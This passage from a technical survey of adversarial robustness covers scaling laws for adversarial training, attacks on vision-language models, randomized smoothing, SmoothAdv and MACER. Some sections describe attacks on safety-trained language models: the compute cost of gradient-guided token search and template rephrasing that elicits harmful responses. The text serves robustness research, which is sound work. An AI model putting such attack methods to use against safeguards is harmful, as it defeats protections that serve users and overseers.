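By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters, on more images, and reached 71.59%. Their largest run produced the 73.71% in the table. It took over 10²¹ operations, compared with about 2 × 10²⁰ for the 2023 record by the same formula, so a gain of three points took at least five times the compute. Research groups can still manage a run of this size, since one current data-centre GPU at its theoretical speed would perform 10²¹ operations in about a month. But that is a lot of compute for classifying small images into ten classes. It is more than a fortieth of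 the compute for training a 7-billion-parameter language model on a trillion words and word pieces.

Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that, even with unlimited perfect generated images, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is a billion times their largest run, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs.

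The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for an exact ceiling. Any prediction nine orders of magnitude beyond the data depends heavily on the formula, and Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three. For images from one of their good generators, the simplest formula, a power law with no floor, predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the floors of 0.56 and 0.55 that the other two give. The three fits lead to similar advice about how to allocate a realistic compute budget, but they do not establish whether or where robustness stops rising.

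A small experiment with people independently supports a ceiling below 100%. AutoAttack defeated the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions, and the three people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling law. The attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 images invalid because too few of the four observers could recover the label. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

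The invalid images explain only some of the network's errors. Without them, its accuracy rises to 79.49%, but human accuracy rises to 96.46%, which leaves a gap of 17 points on pictures that people can still recognise. The human figure is rough, since it comes from three insiders looking at images designed to fool a network rather than people. It still shows that the ℓ∞ ball at 8/255 is a flawed stand-in for changes that don't affect the correct label, and that a network could score 100% on this benchmark only by predicting some labels that are no longer right.

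### ImageNet and web-scale training

ImageNet networks usually take images with 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images and sort them into 1,000 classes. Researchers have kept the computation manageable by weakening the inner attack and shrinking the perturbation set. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes 4/255 as the most common ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet, half the CIFAR-10 value, and uses two PGD steps in training.

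Even two attack steps can take too much compute during training, but one can be too few. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest network, XCiT-L12, reached only 43.78% robust accuracy when trained with one step, although it did slightly better than the next smaller network under 10-step PGD. Training with two steps raised the figure to 47.60%. Another group's Swin-B network scored almost the same under AutoAttack, 47.42%, with a clean accuracy of 75.05%. On ImageNet in 2022, the best of these networks still misclassified more than half of all images under attack, even with perturbations limited to half the size usually allowed on CIFAR-10.

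Developers have since applied adversarial training to collections of images and captions from the web. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. The original had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA uses an existing image encoder fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet pictures with a limit of 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA uses an encoder trained adversarially from the start on web-scale data, and the model was trained adversarially again while learning to follow instructions, both times with a limit of 8/255. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the three scored 0%, 23% and 61% under attack.

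Adversarial training at web scale is feasible, and the resulting model is far more useful under attack than the original. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale, because Delta2-LLaVA also had a larger perturbation set and an extra stage of adversarial training, and either could account for much of its lead.

### Scale without adversarial training

Ordinary models have grown much faster than adversarially trained ones, and their size and training data might make them robust without any inner attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured attack success as the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after they were altered. On average, this share fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training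 data and 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

The two figures come from separate fits and cannot be added, because the larger models in the sample also tended to have more data. A joint fit attributes 12.53 points per tenfold increase to model size and only 0.46 to data. Data quality also mattered. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, even though other models were trained on about 155 times as many images.

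These results do not show worst-case robustness, because no attacker used the model's gradients to search for the most damaging input. The study tested changes of colour and contrast, patterned overlays, pasted objects, image corruptions such as noise and blur, and changes of artistic style. Zimmerli and colleagues leave it to future work whether the trends would survive a gradient-based attack. There is reason to doubt that they would, since the noise-trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues still misclassified most attacked digits.

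McDonald and colleagues provide a partial test with Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images that other researchers had altered using the gradients of several stand-in models. Llama-3.2-Vision, with 90 billion parameters, labelled 63.5% of the clean images correctly but only 27.0% of the altered ones. Qwen-2.5-VL, with 72 billion, fell from 57.0% to 13.0%. Of the much smaller, adversarially trained models, FARE-LLaVA fell from 61.5% to 56.0% and Delta2-LLaVA stayed at 62.0%. The small models chose from 30 labels and the large ones from 1,000, so only the drops in accuracy are comparable. The large models' much bigger drops show that tens of billions of parameters did not replace adversarial training here, even against attacks prepared on other models.

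### Spending compute at inference

Developers can also use more compute when the model answers a question, instead of during training. Earlier work found that language models are better at resisting many attempts to override their instructions when they reason for longer. The benefit was small for altered images. One reasoning model failed on 46% of the Attack-Bard images with the least reasoning tested and 39% with the most.

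McDonald and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial training and inference compute complement each other. A model that has not been trained on attacked images misreads them, and more reasoning about a misread image does not help. Adversarial training makes attacked images more like the training data, so the model can apply its instructions to what the images actually show. If they are right, extra inference compute should help robust models most.

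They tested this by attacking the three LLaVA models with PGD and counting the steps needed to force a chosen wrong answer. To vary inference compute, they repeated a correct description of the image in the prompt up to five times, along with an instruction to trust it over the picture. With a very large ℓ∞ limit of 64/255, the average number of steps rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for the original model, from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE-LLaVA and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA. With a limit of 16/255, the average for FARE-LLaVA rose from 18.8 to 27.2, while no attack on Delta2-LLaVA succeeded within the 100-step limit. Less robust models also benefit, as long as the attack stays closer to what they were trained on.

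The results on Attack-Bard are less decisive. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on altered images by 6.5 points for the original model, 9.5 for FARE-LLaVA and 11 for Delta2-LLaVA. Only the last two gains were statistically significant on the chosen test, and the first two differ by only six of the 200 images. Stronger evidence comes from comparing one model before and after adversarial training. InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, gained little from reasoning for thousands of words until McDonald and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder, after which it gained significantly. In these experiments, inference compute adds to the benefit of adversarial training but does not replace it. It also makes attacks harder, though still possible.

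### The inner attack on text

PGD is harder to apply to language models than to image models because it relies on small changes in the direction of the gradient. A pixel can change slightly, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. An attacker can use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens might help, but these estimates are unreliable, so the search has to run the model on many candidates.

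Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, calculate the computation needed for a common search of this type. Each step takes a gradient, which they count as three forward passes through the model, and then uses 128 more forward passes to test candidate replacements. A PGD step on an image takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so a step of text search takes about 44 times as much as a PGD step on a model of the same size and an input of the same length. A 64-step search would need almost 8,400 forward passes to produce one training example, compared with about 30 for ten-step PGD.

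One way around this is to attack a language model's embeddings, the lists of real numbers into which it first converts tokens. An inner attack can shift these numbers directly, so PGD works as it does for images, with no candidates to test, and each step again takes about as much compute as three forward passes. But a shifted embedding usually matches no token, so training defends against inputs that nobody can type. These inputs also lie within a small distance of each original embedding, whereas a real attacker replaces whole tokens and can move much further. Only a test against attacks on actual text can show whether the robustness carries over.

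Size alone gives language models some protection, though less than the raw increase in attack compute would imply. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the compute an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests against Qwen2.5 models with ordinary safety training. From 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, it rose 20-fold for the gradient-guided search. Most of this rise is explained by the larger model having 14 times as many parameters, which makes each pass take about 14 times as much compute. For attacks that rephrase a request using ready-made templates, the compute needed rose only 2.8-fold, and these attacks still succeeded on 94% of requests against the largest model.

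### Defence compute for Pythia classifiers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, point out that earlier research had mostly studied attacks against models and defences of fixed size. They adversarially trained classifiers built on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text, and released the results of every run. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, the study found that increasing model size alone does not consistently improve robustness, and that at a fixed model size, extra compute helps the attacker more than the defender. Larger models gained more from adversarial training, which might eventually give the defender the advantage.

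Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed these data, having registered the method before looking at any outcome. The question was how the cost of reaching a fixed level of robustness grows with the model. Canale counted all the compute spent on adversarial training, including the inner attack, until a 128-step gradient-guided search succeeded on at most 10% of test examples. Attack success also had to remain that low at the next check, and clean accuracy could not change by more than two points. The formula is:

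defence compute = a × N^α

N is the number of parameters, which ranged from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion. Every Pythia model was pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute is proportional to N. An exponent of 1 would mean that the compute needed for defence is a constant fraction of pretraining compute, and a lower exponent means that the fraction shrinks as models grow.

| Task | Estimated exponent | 95% interval | Interval adjusted for eight analyses |
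|---|---|---|---|
| Spam detection | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 |

For spam detection, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much defence compute. As a share of pretraining compute, however, this fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach the target, but this offset only part of the extra compute each example required. Canale required the adjusted interval to lie entirely below 0.9 before concluding that scaling helps. The first three tasks meet this condition, and WordLength narrowly misses it.

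The estimates are less certain than their intervals suggest, because Howe and colleagues did not train every size in the same way. To keep compute similar, they gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only five, and for every model they strengthened the inner attack from 8 to 64 steps over the course of training. The small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks, which plausibly inflated their compute and made the exponent look too low. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent for spam detection was 0.25, but its interval, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the full estimate is too low. Compute may also rise more steeply at the larger sizes, though the evidence is not statistically significant.

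The target matters as much as the exponent because it limits the attacker to 128 search steps. Training used attacks of the same type, so the figures do not show what it would take to defend against an attacker who searches longer or uses a different type of attack. Classifying messages as spam or not spam is also much simpler than writing free text, as an assistant does, and Canale draws no conclusion about assistants.

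Howe and colleagues also trained the classifiers against random token changes, a weaker inner attack that takes less compute than gradient-guided changes. No model of any size got attack success down to the 10% target on any of the four tasks, at any level of compute in the data. The lowest values were between 15% and 35%, so there is no exponent to estimate for training with this weaker attack.

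## Randomized smoothing: a certified radius from noise

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a network is robust, and the verifiers that could prove it are too slow for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by having the network classify noisy copies of the image and vote on the answer. The result is provably stable within an ℓ2 distance that depends only on the noise level and on how one-sided the vote is, so the proof works for a network of any size or design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. At the time, no other kind of certificate had worked on full-resolution ImageNet images.

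### The smoothed classifier

Smoothing starts from a base model f, which can be any classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier g from it:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + δ) = c ), where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise δ is Gaussian, and its coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 is very heavy noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise has a Euclidean length of about 0.5 × √3072, or 28. The alterations that smoothing can certify at this noise level are shorter than 2. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise drowns out these small, deliberate changes.

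Goodfellow and colleagues found that adding noise during training did little to protect a network. Smoothing differs because it also adds noise when it classifies an image. Its certificate applies only to the vote g, so the base model f may still be easy to attack.

### The theorem

Let p_A be the probability that f gives its most likely class, A, when we add noise to x, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns A for every alteration with an ℓ2 length below

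R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ maps a probability back to z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The theorem still holds if we replace p_A with a lower bound and p_B with an upper bound.

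In practice, it is simpler to bound only the top class. The other classes share a probability of 1 − p_A, so p_B cannot be larger than that. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

This simpler formula gives a positive radius only when p_A is above 0.5. The two-class formula can also give one when p_A is lower. For example, it gives a radius of 0.15 when σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2.

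### Why the radius holds

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and we know only that the base model f assigns A to noisy copies of x with probability p_A. To prove the guarantee, we find the worst such f, which is the one that assigns A least often to noisy copies of x + δ, where δ is a fixed perturbation.

The noisy copies of x and of x + δ follow the same bell-shaped distribution around different centres. The ratio of the second density to the first depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises exponentially with that distance. The opponent therefore does best by assigning A to the points where the ratio is lowest, which are those furthest back in the opposite direction. This argument is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical hypothesis testing. The worst f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from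 x. For this f, the probability of A after the alteration is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the alteration. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the boundary is 0.64 away. An alteration of length 0.3 lowers the probability of A to about 0.75, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 0.5, where the vote is tied. Any other f with the same p_A does at least as well.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the same result by showing that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. An alteration of length ‖δ‖ can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by the same amount. The two values cannot meet until 2‖δ‖/σ equals their original gap, which gives the two-class formula. Applying Φ⁻¹ allows larger certified radii. Because p_A cannot exceed 1, the Lipschitz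 constant they derive for the untransformed probability would limit the radius to about 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote.

The formula is tight. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because for any alteration longer than the certified radius, some base model with the same probabilities changes its smoothed answer. For a linear base model, the certificate is exact. In the earlier linear example, smoothing gives the true ℓ2 radius of 0.179 at every noise level.

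For a particular nonlinear model, however, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true robust radius, as a one-dimensional example from Cohen and colleagues shows. In it, σ = 1 and f outputs B between −0.643 and 0.643 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, A has probability 52% under the noise, so the certified radius is 0.05. Moving x in either direction makes B less likely, because the noise is densest at its centre. The smoothed classifier therefore outputs A for every input, and its true robust radius is infinite.

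### From samples to a certificate

The standard procedure from Cohen and colleagues estimates p_A by sampling and certifies one image as follows:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent class.
2. Run f on n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A from the count, with confidence 1 − α. The usual value of α is 0.001.
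4. If the lower bound is above 0.5, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The procedure chooses the class from a small sample and estimates its probability from a separate, large one. If it used the same sample for both, a class that won by luck would look more likely than it is. If the class chosen from the small sample is wrong, its frequency in the large sample will usually be below 0.5 and the procedure will abstain. The lower bound on p_A comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which excludes values of p_A that would make a count as high as the observed one too improbable.

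For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies receive class A. The lower bound on the share is then about 0.900, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Within this radius, an attacker could change 100 pixel values by 16 levels each on the 0–255 scale. An ℓ∞ change of size s to an image with d values has an ℓ2 length of at most s√d, so on CIFAR-10 a radius of 0.64 also certifies an ℓ∞ limit of about 2.9/255. The common limit of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74.

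The number of samples puts a hard cap on the radius. In the best case, all n copies receive the same class. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound is the value of p at which pⁿ = α:

largest certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the cap is about 3.8σ, even for a model that always gives the same answer and so has an infinite true radius. Ten times as many samples would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ.

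Certification is slow because it runs the network 100,000 times per image. On one graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, and they certified only 500 ImageNet images. At the ImageNet speed, certifying 50,000 images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026), one of several attempts to make certification faster. Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer samples. With 100 noisy copies per image, a smoothed ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds, was right 65% of the time and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%. These rates apply to unaltered images. Under the theorem, an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can't change the true majority, but may be able to bring the vote close to a tie and make the classifier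 abstain far more often.

Sampling also explains why the procedure usually leaves out p_B. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the two-class formula needs bounds that hold for all classes at once. The standard correction divides α by the number of classes, which loosens every bound. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each bound may fail with a probability of only one in a million. They show with a counterexample that splitting α between only the top two classes is invalid, and instead group the unlikely classes together so that fewer bounds need correcting. The formula without p_B loses little when most of the remaining probability belongs to a single runner-up, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical.

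### Gaussian training

The theorem holds for any base model, but the radius is useful only if the model classifies noisy images correctly. Gaussian noise in high dimensions almost never has a length near zero, and on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, nearly all noisy copies lie about 14 units from the original image. These copies are unlike the training data of a network trained on clean images, so the network may give them many different labels or give most of them the same wrong label.

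Gaussian training therefore adds noise to the training images, usually at the same σ as in certification, and keeps the original labels:

minimise over θ: E [ (1/m) · Σ L(fθ(x + δᵢ), y) ], with δ₁, …, δₘ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

It uses no inner attack, and each noisy copy takes one forward and one backward pass. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports the following results on CIFAR-10 with m = 4. The last three columns give certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0.

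| σ | Cap on the radius | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3.81 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |

The zeros come from the cap of 3.8σ and do not indicate whether an attack would succeed. Larger noise raises the cap but destroys more of the image, so clean accuracy falls by almost 30 points from the first row to the last. The noise level therefore has to suit the radius needed, and σ = 1.0 is a poor choice for a radius of only 0.5. Cohen and colleagues' own networks had clean accuracies two to five points lower, at 77%, 66% and 47%.

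Larger images tolerate more noise because a network can average neighbouring pixels. Averaging 4 × 4 blocks cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter while leaving the main shapes visible. At σ = 1.0 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues still had a clean accuracy of 44% and a certified accuracy of 12% at a radius of 3.0.

### SmoothAdv: attacking the vote during training

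Gaussian training fits the network to noisy copies of each original image, without searching for nearby images at which the vote would change. SmoothAdv, from Salman and colleagues, adds an inner attack that searches for them.

A vote gives an attacker no useful gradient, because a small change to the image usually leaves every noisy copy's answer unchanged. SmoothAdv therefore averages the class probabilities that the network outputs and ignores its final answers. Let F(x)_y be the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. The attack looks for

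x̂ = the point x′ within ℓ2 distance ε of x that maximises −log( (1/m) · Σ F(x′ + δᵢ)_y )

The attacker has to average the probabilities of the correct class over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm. Suppose there are two noisy copies, and the attacker can reduce their probabilities either to 0.9 and 0.001 or to 0.3 each. The second option does more damage to the smoothed classifier because the average is 0.30 instead of 0.45. But if the attacker averaged the negative logarithms of the probabilities, the first option would score 3.51 and the second only 1.20. That objective rewards fooling one noisy copy completely. Cohen and colleagues had tried it and found the attack ineffective.

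Each training step does the following for every image x in the batch:

1. Draw m noise vectors δ₁, …, δₘ.
2. Starting from x, take T steps of PGD on the objective above to reach x̂. Every step uses the same m noise vectors, which helps to keep the attack stable.
3. Add the same noise vectors to x̂, and update the weights to lower the average loss on these m noisy copies.

A weak inner attack is less of a problem in SmoothAdv than in ordinary adversarial training, where it can leave a network that only appears robust. SmoothAdv uses the attack only to train the base model. The sampling procedure that certifies the smoothed model does not use an attack, so if the training attack misses damaging points, the certified radii may be smaller but are still valid.

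Salman and colleagues reported higher certified accuracies than Cohen and colleagues, taking each group's best result at each radius. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. On ImageNet, it rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at 2.0. The CIFAR-10 gains are somewhat inflated because Salman and colleagues picked the best of several hundred settings separately for each radius. Sun and colleagues instead compared one network per method and noise level. At σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv had a certified accuracy of 33.7% at a radius of 1.0, ten points above Gaussian training, and a clean accuracy of 65.3%, about three points below it. At σ = 0.25, the drop in clean accuracy was larger, from 81.3% with Gaussian training to 73.4% with SmoothAdv, and SmoothAdv's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was also slightly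 lower. Trading accuracy at small radii for accuracy at large ones also affects the average certified radius, which Sun and colleagues criticise as a biased measure.

Adversarial training helps most when the attack targets the smoothed classifier. Salman and colleagues also trained base models with ordinary PGD, with and without noise added afterwards, and these had lower certified accuracy once smoothed. Using more noise samples in the inner attack tended to raise certified accuracy. A larger ε raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered it at small ones. Pre-training on downsampled ImageNet images and adding 500,000 unlabelled images together raised certified accuracy from 73% to 81% at a radius of 0.25, but did not help at radii of 1.0 and above.

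SmoothAdv is expensive because every attack step has to process every noisy copy. With m noise samples and T attack steps, one update takes about

m × (T + 1)

forward and backward passes per image, including those that update the weights. The heaviest CIFAR-10 setting, m = 8 and T = 10, needs 88. Ordinary ten-step PGD training needs 11, and Gaussian training with one noisy copy needs one. Depending on m and T, training on CIFAR-10 took from a few hours to a few days on one GPU. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used a single noise sample and at most two attack steps, and training still took up to six days on four GPUs, compared with about two days for Gaussian training. Zhai and colleagues designed MACER to enlarge the certified radius without these attack steps.

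## Maximising the certified radius without attacks: MACER

The smoothing theorem gives the certified radius as a formula, so a trainer can try to enlarge the radius directly. MACER, short for "maximising the certified radius", does this with a loss that contains no inner attack. The formula can't be used directly in the loss because a vote has no useful gradient and the slope of Φ⁻¹ is unbounded, and most of the method deals with these two problems.

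### From certified error to a training loss

Zhai and colleagues start from the certified error at a chosen radius ε. The smoothed classifier g makes this error on an input x if it misclassifies x, or if it classifies x correctly but has a certified radius R(x) below ε:

certified error = 1[ g(x) ≠ y ] + 1[ g(x) = y and R(x) < ε ]

Here 1[·] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. TRADES splits robust error in a similar way, but it needs an attack to estimate how easily an input can cross the decision boundary, whereas MACER uses the certified radius.

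Both terms are flat except where they jump between 0 and 1, so their gradients cannot guide training. MACER replaces each term with an upper bound that has a slope. For misclassification it uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. This is an upper bound only up to a constant factor. The classifier can misclassify an input while giving the correct class a probability of almost 0.5, and the cross-entropy is then about 0.69, while the misclassification term is 1.

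For an insufficient radius, MACER uses a hinge loss, which penalises a correctly classified input in proportion to how far its radius falls short of a target:

λ · max( ε + ε̃ − R(x), 0 )

The target exceeds ε by a margin ε̃. If R(x) is below ε, it falls short of the target by more than ε̃, so the penalty is above 1 whenever λ is at least 1/ε̃. The penalty is zero once R(x) reaches the target.

### Soft smoothing

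MACER gets around the missing gradient as SmoothAdv does, by averaging class probabilities instead of counting votes. Zhai and colleagues call this soft randomized smoothing. The network produces a raw score u_c for each class c, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

z_c(x) = exp( β u_c(x) ) / Σ exp( β u_j(x) ), summed over all classes j

Let ẑ_c be the average of z_c over the noisy copies. The soft radius of a correctly classified input is then

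R(x) = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) − Φ⁻¹(ẑ_r) ]

where y is the correct class and r is the class with the next highest average. With exact averages, this is a valid certified radius for the classifier that picks the class with the highest average probability. The Lipschitz argument of Salman and colleagues covers any function with values between 0 and 1, not only vote shares.

The factor β controls how closely the probabilities resemble votes. Suppose there are two classes, σ = 0.25, and every noisy copy gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 at β = 1. The vote is unanimous, so sampling would certify the largest possible radius, about 0.95. The soft radius at β = 1 is only 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.6) = 0.06. At β = 16, the same raw scores give a probability of 0.998 and a soft radius of 0.74. As β grows, the soft radius approaches the one based on votes.

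MACER uses soft smoothing only for training and certifies the finished model by counting votes. Zhai and colleagues compared certificates based on votes and on averaged probabilities for nine CIFAR-10 models, and votes consistently gave the larger radius. Part of the difference comes from the statistical bounds. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the bound they used for averaged probabilities can't certify a radius above about 3.57σ, even if every sample gives the correct class a probability of 1, while the limit for votes is 3.8σ.

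### Keeping the gradient finite

Maximising R(x) directly would still be unstable because the slope of Φ⁻¹ rises from about 2.9 at a probability of 0.7 to 37 at 0.99 and 2,500 at 0.9999. Inputs whose noisy copies almost all receive the same prediction would therefore dominate each update.

The hinge loss prevents this by dropping an input from the radius term once its radius is large enough. Let ξ be the difference in square brackets in the soft radius, so that R = σξ/2. Zhai and colleagues set the cut-off on ξ instead of on the radius, and call it γ:

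γ = 2(ε + ε̃)/σ

The MACER paper proves that the slope is bounded as long as ξ stays below γ, but the bound is large. With two classes and γ = 8, an input leaves the radius term when its correct-class probability reaches 0.99997, where the slope of Φ⁻¹ is about 7,500.

The complete loss for one input is

−log ẑ_y + (λσ/2) · max( γ − ξ, 0 ) · 1[ ẑ_y is the highest average ]

and each training step does the following for every image x in the batch:

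1. Draw k noise vectors from N(0, σ²I) and run the network on the k noisy copies.
2. Average the softmax probabilities over the copies.
3. If the correct class has the highest average, find the runner-up and compute ξ. Otherwise, leave out the radius term.
4. Compute the loss and update the weights to lower it.

MACER's results depend on four settings. A larger k gives better estimates of the averages but takes proportionally more computation. A larger weight λ increases the radii but lowers clean accuracy, and γ sets the radius at which the penalty stops. A large β brings the soft radius closer to the true radius but can make training unstable, so Zhai and colleagues apply it only to the radius term. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, they used k = 16, λ = 12, γ = 8 and β = 16. With k = 1 and λ = 0, the method reduces to Gaussian training.

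### One input worked through

Suppose that at σ = 0.25 the averaged probability is 0.7 for the correct class and 0.2 for the runner-up. For simplicity, the example uses the same averages in both terms of the loss.

- Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.524 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) = −0.842, so ξ = 1.366 and the radius is 0.125 × 1.366 = 0.171.
- The cross-entropy is −log 0.7 = 0.36.
- The robustness loss is (12 × 0.25/2) × (8 − 1.366) = 9.95.

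Training follows the slopes of the two terms, and these differ less than the terms' values do. A small increase in the correct class's probability lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 1.4 and the robustness loss at a rate of 4.3, so the robustness loss influences training about three times as strongly.

If the input were misclassified, even narrowly, its robustness loss would be zero. Once it became correctly classified, the loss would jump to about 12, then fall as the radius grew. The jump does not affect gradient descent, which follows only the slope on either side. Training therefore relies on the cross-entropy alone, not the radius term, to correct misclassified inputs.

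With γ = 8, the penalty stops at a radius of 0.125 × 8 = 1.0, slightly beyond the 0.95 that 100,000 samples can certify at this noise level. For any noise level σ, these limits are 4σ and 3.8σ. The soft radius can still reach the cut-off during training because it is estimated from 16 copies without the safety margin of a confidence bound. Lower cut-offs did worse in tests. With γ = 2, the penalty stops at a radius of 0.25, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 was 26%, compared with 43% for γ = 8.

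### Original results and training time

Zhai and colleagues rank methods by average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. They timed all methods on the same machine, using one GPU for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The results at σ = 0.25 were:

| Dataset | Training method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total hours | ACR |
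|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 31 | 150 | 1.3 | 0.416 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 1,990 | 150 | 82.9 | 0.538 |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 504 | 440 | 61.6 | 0.556 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian | 2,155 | 90 | 53.9 | 0.470 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 7,724 | 90 | 193.1 | 0.528 |
| ImageNet | MACER | 3,537 | 120 | 117.9 | 0.544 |

MACER had the highest ACR on both datasets and took less time to train than SmoothAdv. Although it avoids attacks, it still took 47 times as long as Gaussian training on CIFAR-10. Each epoch took 16 times as long, as expected with 16 noisy copies of each image, and MACER ran for almost three times as many epochs. On ImageNet, two noisy copies were enough, and MACER took about twice as long as Gaussian training.

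MACER's small lead over SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 depended on the extra epochs. When Zhai and colleagues stopped MACER after 150 epochs, training had taken 21 hours, a quarter of SmoothAdv's time. Its ACR was 0.531, slightly below SmoothAdv's 0.538. At σ = 0.5, however, the shorter run reached 0.712, compared with 0.709 for SmoothAdv.

MACER's gain over Gaussian training came only partly from the radius term. Zhai and colleagues also trained with λ = 0, which removes the radius term but keeps the 16 noisy copies. At σ = 0.25, this gave an ACR of 0.488, about halfway between Gaussian training's 0.416 and MACER's 0.556. The radius term mattered far more at σ = 0.5, where ACR was 0.491 with Gaussian training, 0.515 with λ = 0 and 0.726 with the full method.

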